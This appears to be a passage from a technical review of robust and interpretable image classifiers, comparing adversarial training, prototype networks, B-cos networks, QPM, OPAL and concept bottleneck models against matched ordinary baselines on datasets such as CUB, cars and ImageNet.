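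Robust training gives networks gradient maps that look more meaningful to people. A classifier that adds up weighted pixels shows why. If an attack can change each pixel by at most ε, it does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε against its weight, which lowers the score for the correct class by ε · Σ|w_i|. Suppose ε is 0.2 and one pixel averages 0.3 in pictures of one class and −0.3 in pictures of the other. A weight of 1 on this pixel adds 0.3 to the correct score on average and the attack removes 0.2, so the pixel is still useful. If the averages are 0.05 and −0.05, the attack removes more than the pixel adds, so robust training gives the pixel no weight. An ordinary classifier would use both pixels. The gradient map of a classifier that adds up weighted pixels is its list of weights, so robust training removes from the map the many weak pixels that make it look like noise.

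For deep networks the argument is only approximate, but Tsipras and colleagues found that the maps of robust networks follow edges and other visible features, while the maps of ordinary networks look like noise. They used the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the class probabilities, so the loophole that Srinivas and Fleuret found in the gradients of class scores does not explain the result. However, Tsipras and colleagues judged the maps by eye and called their experiments exploratory.

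### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε. An ordinary network was 92.2% accurate on unaltered pictures.

| ε | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Robust network, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

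Raising ε strengthens the prior and lowers ordinary accuracy, much as raising the penalty weight λ does. Mixing unaltered pictures into each batch recovered some of the lost accuracy but usually reduced accuracy under attack.

More recent robust networks still lose a lot of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with ordinary ones. The table includes only networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

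| Test pictures | ε | Networks | Average difference in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

On ImageNet, the differences ranged from a 20.5-point loss to a 0.4-point gain. The most robust network there was 78.8% accurate on unaltered pictures and 62.1% accurate under attack. Bunzel took the ordinary figures from published sources, so individual comparisons also reflect differences in training recipes. The networks date from 2024 or earlier.

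*Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a method that raises both ordinary and robust accuracy on small collections of pictures, compared with earlier forms of adversarial training. The result does not show that the method avoids losing accuracy relative to ordinary training. Lu and colleagues' simulated development raised accuracy under one strong attack from 11% to 39% and needed less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

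### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the data themselves can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attack, and prove it for an artificial task. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of that average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, but a classifier that uses that feature alone is only 95% accurate.

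In this task, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on unaltered examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and more training data does not help. If photographs contain many weak clues of this kind, a network restricted to what people notice cannot use them.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) questions whether the result from this artificial task applies to photographs. The two classes overlap in the artificial task, but in four real image collections, pictures from different classes were much further apart than the changes an attacker may make. If every cat picture differs from every dog picture by at least 0.2 in some pixel, then a cat picture whose pixels change by at most 4/255 (about 0.016) is still within 0.016 of the original and at least 0.184 from any dog picture. A rule that picks the class of the nearest possible picture would then be perfectly accurate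 and robust. No one can build this rule directly, because a new cat picture may be far from every cat picture in the training set, but since such a rule exists, small changes alone do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on these collections.

The difficulty may then lie in learning from limited data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues proved that adding altered examples with correct labels can increase ordinary error even when a perfect and robust solution exists. Many solutions can fit the data, and the extra examples can change which one training selects. Their remedy is to have an ordinary classifier label additional pictures and use these in robust training, which improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes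 much of the difficulty to the amount of training data.

A shortage of training data could explain why the loss is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per class. However, it also has ten times as many classes to confuse. Tsipras and colleagues' results on handwritten digits fit this explanation less well, because adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few pictures and reduced it when there were many. If a shortage of data were the whole problem, the loss should eventually shrink as pictures are added, but their datasets may have been too small to show this. The evidence supports a large loss of accuracy with existing methods, but it does not establish that robust image classifiers must be less accurate.

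### Are robust networks more like people?

Tsipras and colleagues' maps suggest that they are, and so does a measure based on video. The frames of a video trace a path through a network's features. If x_t is the features of frame t, the change between frames is v_t = x_t − x_{t−1}, and the curvature is the angle between one change and the next. Three frames at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0 degrees, and moving the third to (1, 1) gives 90 degrees. Earlier experiments found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in the raw pixels.

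*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* compares many networks on this measure. Ordinary image classifiers made the paths more curved than in the pixels. Adversarially trained classifiers always had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. In one pair of ResNet-50 networks, the adversarially trained one also gave steadier probabilities from frame to frame. Networks trained to withstand noise, blur or small shifts did not straighten the paths, and copying the early stages of human vision straightened them only in the first layers. Adversarial training therefore makes networks more human-like in this respect, but training for straighter paths would not suit every task. A network that outlines moving objects, for example, has to follow every change between frames.

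*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks also classify images as people do. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks classified differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

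The average of about 50% follows from the design, because whenever one network of a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. But a network that classified like people would have agreed with them clearly more often than the other networks did, and no network did so. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with participants more often. All the networks were robust, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training had made them classify more like people than ordinary training would have.

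## Benchmark comparisons: classifiers built on parts, prototypes and sparse features

Some researchers design classifiers whose last steps are simple enough to trace, because making a network more robust or more human-like does not by itself let people follow its decisions. These classifiers may, for example, add up evidence from small patches of a picture or compare the patches with stored examples. Their developers usually report accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, and in 2026 two groups reported higher accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends largely on which ordinary networks the developers used for comparison.

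### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, the interpretable classifier and the ordinary one have the same backbone, pretraining data, image size and cropping, and each is a single network. Results on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 show how much these conditions matter.

Cropping each photograph to the bird makes the task easier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. With a VGG19 backbone, ProtoPNet was 78.0% accurate on cropped photographs and 72.7% on whole ones, and with DenseNet121 it was 80.2% and 74.4% accurate. Cropping therefore gives ProtoPNet an advantage of five or six percentage points when it is compared with an ordinary network tested on whole photographs.

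Combining networks helps about as much. Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets on whole photographs and reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the best of the three. On cropped photographs, another combination of three reached 84.8%, which they describe as on par with some of the best deep models. A fair test would compare it with a combination of three ordinary networks.

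Comparing models with different backbones can also make an interpretable design look worse than it is. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists ProtoPNet at 79.2% on birds, five points below an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. Chen and colleagues published the same figure for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, an older backbone that reached 82.3% without prototypes. If *OPAL*'s figure comes from there, the prototypes account for 3.1 points of the gap and the older backbone for the rest.

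Pretraining can have the opposite effect. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) reports that an interpretable classifier built on DINOv2 is 88.3% accurate on birds, 4.4 points better than an ordinary ResNet-50. The same type of classifier built on ResNet-50 is one point less accurate than the ordinary network, so the apparent gain comes from DINOv2.

Image size matters because some species differ only in small details. Halving an image's width and height removes three quarters of its pixels and shrinks a wing stripe from four pixels wide to two.

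Even when all these conditions match, a comparison can be misleading if the researchers trained the ordinary network badly. This is the main problem with the newest results.

### BagNet: adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depends on only a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They did this by replacing many of its filters, which combine neighbouring positions, with filters that look at one position at a time. A linear classifier then gives every square some evidence for every class, and the network averages the evidence:

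S_c = (1/N) · Σ_i w_c · f(x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th of N squares, f(x_i) is its list of features, and w_c holds the weights for class c. Suppose a photograph has only three squares, showing a beak, a leg and some water, and their evidence for "flamingo" is 9, 4 and −1. The score is the average, 4, and the beak contributes exactly 3 of it, whatever the other squares show.

This makes mistakes easy to trace. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks, and so confuse them with storks. They often recognise a tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers tend to hold it up for the camera. But the explanation covers only how the network combines evidence from the squares, not how its deep layers compute that evidence from each square.

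BagNet also ignores how the squares are arranged. A photograph of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle. People rely heavily on arrangement, so although BagNet is interpretable in one respect, it doesn't recognize objects the way people do.

BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel squares, and 80.5% with 17-pixel squares, which is about the level of AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues measured about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap is wider for top-1 accuracy. Fel and colleagues reported 63% for BagNet33 in their survey, while Geirhos and colleagues measured 76% for ResNet-50. These figures come from different studies, but a gap of 13 points is too large to be explained by small differences in training. Some loss is expected because BagNet cannot use overall shape at all. BagNet was also slower, processing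 about 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

### ProtoPNet: comparing patches with stored examples

ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of features. It also learns ten prototypes for each species, which are feature lists of the same length. The score of prototype p_j is

g_j = max over positions z of ln[(‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε)]

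where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype are identical. The score rises as the distance shrinks, and only the best-matching patch counts.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its photograph scores 3.954 on a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 on one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At first, each prototype adds its full score to its own species and subtracts half of it from every other species. If these were the only two prototypes, the totals would be

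clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

and the softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 98%.

Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to reduce

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The cluster loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a picture and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all pictures. The separation loss, Sep, is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. The sparrow photograph would contribute 0.02 to Clst and −0.31 to Sep. Training lowers the total by moving patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species.

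At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show a user. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training picture of the same species:

p_j ← the patch z, from training pictures of p_j's species, with the smallest ‖z − p_j‖

The network can then display that patch to show what it compares new pictures with. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, the gap must be at least 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9, which means odds of about a million to one between the two species. The guarantee therefore covers only extremely confident predictions.

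The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. The decision then depends mainly on what the bird resembles and less on ruling out other species.

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on six backbones, using the same cropped photographs and averaging three training runs. ProtoPNet was less accurate on four backbones, by up to 3.5 points, and more accurate on two, by up to 2.9. On average, it was 0.8 points less accurate. Both gains came on VGG networks, whose ordinary versions were the least accurate of the six. The best ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, about two points below the best ordinary network, which reached 82.3%.

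Later designs share prototypes between classes, arrange them in a decision tree or learn them differently. Carretero and colleagues compare eight prototype-based designs, including ProtoPNet, with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. The fairest comparisons are with PIP-Net, MCPNet and LucidPPN, whose developers have used the same backbone. Averaged over the five datasets, PIP-Net was 1.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, MCPNet 2.9 points and LucidPPN 0.8 points. All three were slightly better on pets but 4.5 to 8.8 points worse on dog breeds.

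The displayed patch may also fail to show why the network found a match. Brendel and Bethge point out that two patches can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. As in the part-based networks, the features usually depend on a larger area of the image than the displayed patch. BagNet avoids this problem but is considerably less accurate.

### B-cos networks: one linear map for each picture

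The B-cos design changes every layer of a network and not just the last steps. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results, which gives

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and x. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of w at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

Two units that receive an input of length 1 might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 between their weights and the input. In an ordinary network with weights of length 1, the first output is three times the second. With B = 2, the outputs are 0.81 and 0.09, so the first is nine times the second. A unit's output can't exceed the input's length, ‖x‖, and reaches that limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training the network to score correct classes highly therefore makes its weights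 resemble patterns in the pictures.

The same formula can be written as |cos θ|^(B−1) · (w · x). For any one picture, the first factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. A whole layer is then a matrix, and the matrices of successive layers multiply into a single one:

f(x) = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · x = W(x) · x

Pixel value i contributes W_ci · x_i to the score for class c, where W_ci is the corresponding entry of W(x), and these contributions add up exactly to the score. Many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear map for each picture, but with an added constant that no pixel accounts for, and their maps are hard to interpret.

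This explanation is faithful in that it accounts for the picture's whole score, but the weights W(x) depend on the picture. Covering part of the picture also changes the weights on the remaining pixels, so the score need not fall by the amount that the covered pixels contributed. In BagNet, by contrast, covering several well-separated regions changes the score by the sum of their separate effects.

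The power B works much like the penalty weight λ. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports the accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different values of B. Accuracy was 93.5% with B = 1, which makes the network piecewise linear like an ordinary one, 93.8% with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. Larger values made the explanations better at locating objects. The test for this placed pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the evidence for each class fell on the right picture. A moderate B thus improved the explanations with almost no loss of accuracy, while B = 2.5 lowered accuracy by about a point.

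Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of VGG-11, ResNet-34, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 performed similarly to the ordinary networks on ImageNet. The 2023 work extends the design to ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

These networks had to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts networks that are already trained. B-cos networks receive six colour values per pixel (red, green, blue and the opposite of each) so that the explanations can appear in colour. To convert the first layer, the method gives each original colour half its old weight and gives its opposite the negative of that half. After the usual rescaling of pixel values, the output is exactly the same as before. The method then removes the constants, raises B from 1 to 2 and continues training so that the network can adapt.

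A converted DenseNet-121 matched the accuracy of a B-cos version trained from scratch with 4.7 times less training, and a converted small vision transformer did so with 9 times less. Arya and colleagues also report that converted networks were often more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary networks they were converted from. This comparison favours conversion, because the converted networks were trained further after the original training. To show that the B-cos design itself raises accuracy, researchers would have to train the ordinary networks for the same additional time.

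### QPM: five features for each class

In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on birds, each species' score is a weighted sum of 2,048 features, which makes 409,600 weights for 200 species. *QPM* (Zimmermann et al., 2025) assigns each species five features from a shared pool of 50, and the species' score is the unweighted sum of those five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50, so 200 species can easily have different sets.

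Training starts with an ordinary final layer and a loss that encourages the features to respond to different parts of the picture. An optimisation program then selects the 50 features and assigns five to each class, favouring features that correlate strongly with the class and differ from each other. The network trains again with the assignment fixed, and the features adapt to it.

The result is a short description of each class that people can compare with the descriptions of other classes. In one of Zimmermann and colleagues' networks, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which ornithologists also use to distinguish the two species.

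With a ResNet-50 backbone, QPM was 82.9% accurate on uncropped bird images and 92.1% on cars, compared with 83.9% and 92.5% for the ordinary network. *QPM* also applies the method to ImageNet and describes it as narrowing the gap to the ordinary network, so some loss evidently remains.

DINO-QPM applies the same method to DINOv2 without changing DINOv2's weights. A small trained network converts the features of each patch, and the classifier averages them over the picture. DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, against 87.9% and 91.7% for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on DINOv2's summary of the whole picture. With only four features per class from a pool of 40, it was just as accurate.

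The probe is a weak baseline, however. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their probe scored lower than the one in the original DINOv2 work, which could also use several layers and the averaged patch features. DINO-QPM also has an extra trained network that the probe lacks. The version of DINO-QPM before feature selection is closer in design, but it reached only 78.1% on birds, ten points less than the probe, so it is a poor baseline too. DINO-QPM probably loses little or no accuracy, but these results don't establish that choosing five features per class improves accuracy.

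Zimmermann and colleagues also found that 95.0% of DINO-QPM's evidence fell on or just around the bird, against 42.6% for the probe. This may overstate how local the evidence is, because vision transformers mix information between patches, as Aniraj and colleagues found. DINO-QPM did worse with a larger version of DINOv2 (86.5%), and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the larger version's patch features contain too little information about the whole picture. If so, some of the standard version's accuracy comes from this mixing.

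### OPAL: prototypes fixed in advance

OPAL, from August 2026, presents the strongest published case that prototypes can raise accuracy. Earlier prototype networks had to learn features and prototypes together, which usually required several training stages and extra loss terms. OPAL fixes the prototypes before training. Each class has five dedicated output channels, each acting as a prototype.

At every position in the picture, a softmax makes the channels of all the classes compete, so that one position cannot strongly support several prototypes. The network keeps each channel's highest value and the position where it occurred. It then scales the list of highest values to length 1, giving z, and scores each class by its distance from a fixed target:

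score_c = −‖z − a_c‖

The target a_c has equal values in the five channels of class c and zeros elsewhere. With only two classes and two channels each, the target for the first class would be (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). A z of (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.14 from that target, while a z of (0.99, 0, 0.1, 0.1), which concentrates the evidence in one channel, is 0.77 from it. OPAL therefore rewards a network for finding several parts of an object, much as the penalty on the gate does in Zhou and colleagues' part-based network.

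Carretero and colleagues added OPAL to nine backbones and tested each on five datasets, training the ordinary and interpretable versions in the same way. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of the 45 pairs. The mean gain was 2.94 points, and the largest drop was 1.0.

The gains average 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only about 0.9 on the other three collections. The ordinary networks also look undertrained on cars and birds. On cropped bird images of the same size, Chen and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-152 was 81.5% accurate, while Carretero and colleagues' was 76.0% accurate. Adding OPAL raised Carretero and colleagues' result to 80.7%, which is 4.7 points above their own baseline but 0.8 points below Chen and colleagues' baseline.

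Other figures support the same conclusion. The small and base versions of ConvNeXt scored lower than the tiny version on both birds and cars, although larger networks usually do better. The ordinary ResNet-50 was 71.9% accurate on cars, while Zimmermann and colleagues report 92.5% for theirs, which is higher than any of the nine networks achieved with OPAL. Differences in image size could explain part of the gap between the two ResNet-50 results, but not the results for ResNet-152.

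Carretero and colleagues trained every network for 30 passes through the data at one fixed learning rate, and held back a fifth of the training pictures where a collection had no validation set. This shared recipe may still suit OPAL better than an ordinary classifier. OPAL's distances lie between 0 and √2, so with 200 species the softmax cannot give any species a probability above about 2%, whereas an ordinary network can give probabilities close to 100% on its training pictures. This limit may act as a regulariser, which would help when pictures are scarce but has nothing to do with recognising parts.

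An experiment with ConvNeXt-Tiny supports this suspicion. Full OPAL raised average accuracy over the five collections from 88.8% to 90.3%. A version that kept the fixed targets but left out both the competition between channels and the selection of a single best position reached 90.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the targets, which an otherwise ordinary network could also use. The two omitted mechanisms, which tie each prototype to a place in the picture, added the rest.

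They did improve the prototypes. On birds, a measure of how consistently each prototype matches the same anatomical part rose from 40.3 to 50.5 out of 100. Huang and Li's regulariser had a similar effect on faces. Accuracy does not rise with consistency across designs, either. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, at 71.2, but was four points less accurate on birds than OPAL.

### From birds and cars to ImageNet

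Most of these results come from datasets that each cover one kind of object. Bird species, for example, have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, so classifiers built on parts and prototypes suit them well. ImageNet's classes are far more varied. It also has about a hundred times as many pictures as CUB, so if these methods help most when data is scarce, their advantage there should be smaller or absent.

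The few available results are consistent with this. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 76.1%, but raised it by 2.8 points on a texture dataset and by 2.3 points on a scene dataset. These gains suggest that the benefit does not depend on objects having clear parts, and again that it comes from the fixed targets. The loss on ImageNet is too small to mean much, given the errors in the labels. Zimmermann and colleagues tested DINO-QPM only on birds and cars. BagNet lost much more accuracy on ImageNet, while B-cos networks reportedly have accuracy similar to that of standard networks. These results show that accuracy on ImageNet depends more on the type of constraint than on whether a model is interpretable by design.

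### Prototypes in medical imaging

Prototypes suit medical imaging because radiologists also compare a scan with earlier cases. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies of prototype methods in medical imaging up to November 2026, more than four fifths of them published since the start of 2024, and examined 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 explain a decision by pointing to parts of the image or to similar cases, and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Many of the others use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from a few labelled scans. The 101 studies are not a representative sample, because Le and colleagues kept every study of the rarer tasks but chose studies of the two most common tasks for the novelty of their methods.

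The survey also warns that a prototype may match something irrelevant, such as a text marker on an X-ray. If the network displays its prototypes, a researcher may notice this and set that prototype's weight to zero. This could make the classifier more reliable in other hospitals but less accurate on test images from the original hospital, where the marker may still predict the disease.

### Matched pairs

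The table gives accuracy in per cent, which is top-1 for every method except BagNet. The two BagNet figures come from different studies, while both figures in every other pair come from the same study. For B-cos, the ordinary network is the same network with B = 1. The OPAL rows are a selection from its 45 pairs, plus ImageNet. The three largest gains are for OPAL with ResNet-152, OPAL with ConvNeXt-Base and ProtoPNet with VGG19. In each case, the ordinary network scored below other ordinary networks on the same collection.

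| Design | Backbone | Pictures | Ordinary | Interpretable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | ResNet-50 | ImageNet (top-5) | about 93 | 87.6 | about −5 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG16 | Birds, cropped | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG19 | Birds, cropped | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | Birds, cropped | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | Birds, cropped | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
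| ProtoPNet | DenseNet121 | Birds, cropped | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet161 | Birds, cropped | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |
| B-cos, B = 2 | Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 93.2 | −0.3 |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | Birds, whole | 83.9 | 82.9 | −1.0 |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | Cars | 92.5 | 92.1 | −0.4 |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 | Birds, whole | 87.9 | 88.3 | +0.4 |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 | Cars | 91.7 | 94.0 | +2.3 |
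| OPAL | ResNet-152 | Birds, cropped | 76.0 | 80.7 | +4.7 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Birds, cropped | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Base | Cars | 82.1 | 91.4 | +9.3 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Cars | 87.8 | 90.3 | +2.5 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Dogs, cropped | 85.3 | 86.9 | +1.6 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 76.7 | 76.1 | −0.6 |

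## Benchmark comparisons: classifiers that decide through named concepts

Prototypes and shared features show a user which evidence a classifier relied on, but the user still has to work out what each of them means. A concept bottleneck model instead scores a picture on named attributes, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then computes the class from those scores alone. On ImageNet, the best recent model with a check for hidden information is about four points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the named attributes, because models that use random words in their place can sometimes be nearly as accurate.

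### From attributes to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts. The first, g, turns a picture x into concept scores, and the second, f, turns the scores into a class. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the attributes from pictures and f to predict the class from the true attributes. The two parts meet only after training.
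- Sequential training teaches g first, and then trains f on g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a single loss.

The joint loss is

L = L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

where y is the correct class and c_j is 1 if the picture has attribute j and 0 if it does not. The second term is a perceptual prior of the usual form. With λ at zero, the concept units have no reason to match the attributes. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training.

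On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes and an Inception v3 backbone.

| Training | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |

For the ordinary network, the attribute figure comes from linear classifiers that the researchers trained afterwards on its features. Joint training lowered species accuracy by 2.4 points, and the other two methods lowered it by more than six. The joint model was less constrained, since λ was only 0.01 and f could influence what the concept scores meant.

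A bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.42 with joint or sequential training and 0.44 with ordinary training. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary one, as the theory of scarce data predicts for a good prior. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of the information needed for grading.

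The bottleneck models were also more accurate when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted photos of each bird species onto one type of scene for training and a different one for testing. The ordinary network's accuracy was 37%, and the bottleneck models reached 50% to 52%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it.

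### Correcting an attribute

A person who disagrees with one of the concept scores can change it, and the model then recomputes the class. Suppose a small classifier knows two species and computes their scores as

red-winged blackbird = black body + 4 × red shoulder

Brewer's blackbird = black body + 2 × pale eye

In one photograph, the bird's shoulder is in shadow. The model gives "black body" 0.9, "red shoulder" 0.2 and "pale eye" 0.6, so the red-winged blackbird scores 1.7 and Brewer's blackbird scores 2.1. The softmax converts these scores to a 60% probability for Brewer's blackbird. A birdwatcher notices some red and changes "red shoulder" to 1, which raises the red-winged blackbird's score to 4.9 and its probability to 94%.

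Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted attributes with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten signs in the X-rays reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes.

Corrections helped independent models most, because their second part had learned from true attributes. When Koh and colleagues gave the joint X-ray model a very small λ, corrections made its predictions slightly worse, because its "bone spur" score no longer quite matched what radiologists mean by the term. A model that is more accurate on its own can therefore be harder to correct.

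The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that experts never make mistakes, and they gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. Each correction therefore supplied the species' typical attributes, which may differ from those visible in the photograph.

### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling 112 attributes by hand is feasible for CUB but not for a collection as large as ImageNet. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the human annotators with two existing models. One was GPT-3, a language model, which they asked for the important features of each class, the things people often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases that were too long, too similar to each other or too close to a class name.

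Next, CLIP scored how well each remaining phrase fitted each training picture. For every phrase, the program learned a weighted sum of the backbone's features that tracked CLIP's scores across the pictures. It cubed both sets of scores before comparing them, so that the best-fitting pictures counted most. It dropped phrases that it could not match well. Finally, it trained a sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, to predict the class from the concept scores. Each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

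The table compares this model with two ordinary classifiers on the same backbone, one of them equally sparse.

| Pictures | Ordinary | Ordinary, sparse | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |

On ImageNet, the concept model was 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, but sparsity alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. On scene images, the concepts recovered about half of the accuracy lost to sparsity.

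Other methods rely on CLIP even more. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, for about 20 cents, and trains only a linear layer on CLIP's unchanged features.

Stronger backbones have narrowed the accuracy gap. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested four backbones on a 100-class version of ImageNet. When SigLIP scored the concepts, the concept models were 0.4 to 1.2 points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same features. The best concept model reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for the linear classifier. When SAIL scored the concepts instead, the gap was 3.0 to 5.7 points.

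### Concepts arranged in a hierarchy

A flat list of concepts can produce contradictory explanations, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for the same cat. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, avoid this with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They represent each class by the average CLIP features of its pictures, and each broader category by the average of the categories directly below it. A concept is then the difference between a category and the one above it. For a cat, the sum is

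cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Given a new picture, the method searches down from the top of the hierarchy. At each level it considers only the categories below the ones it has already chosen, and it keeps the few partial paths that best reconstruct the picture's features. Because it keeps several, one wrong choice near the top does not necessarily ruin the result. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the weights along the chosen path.

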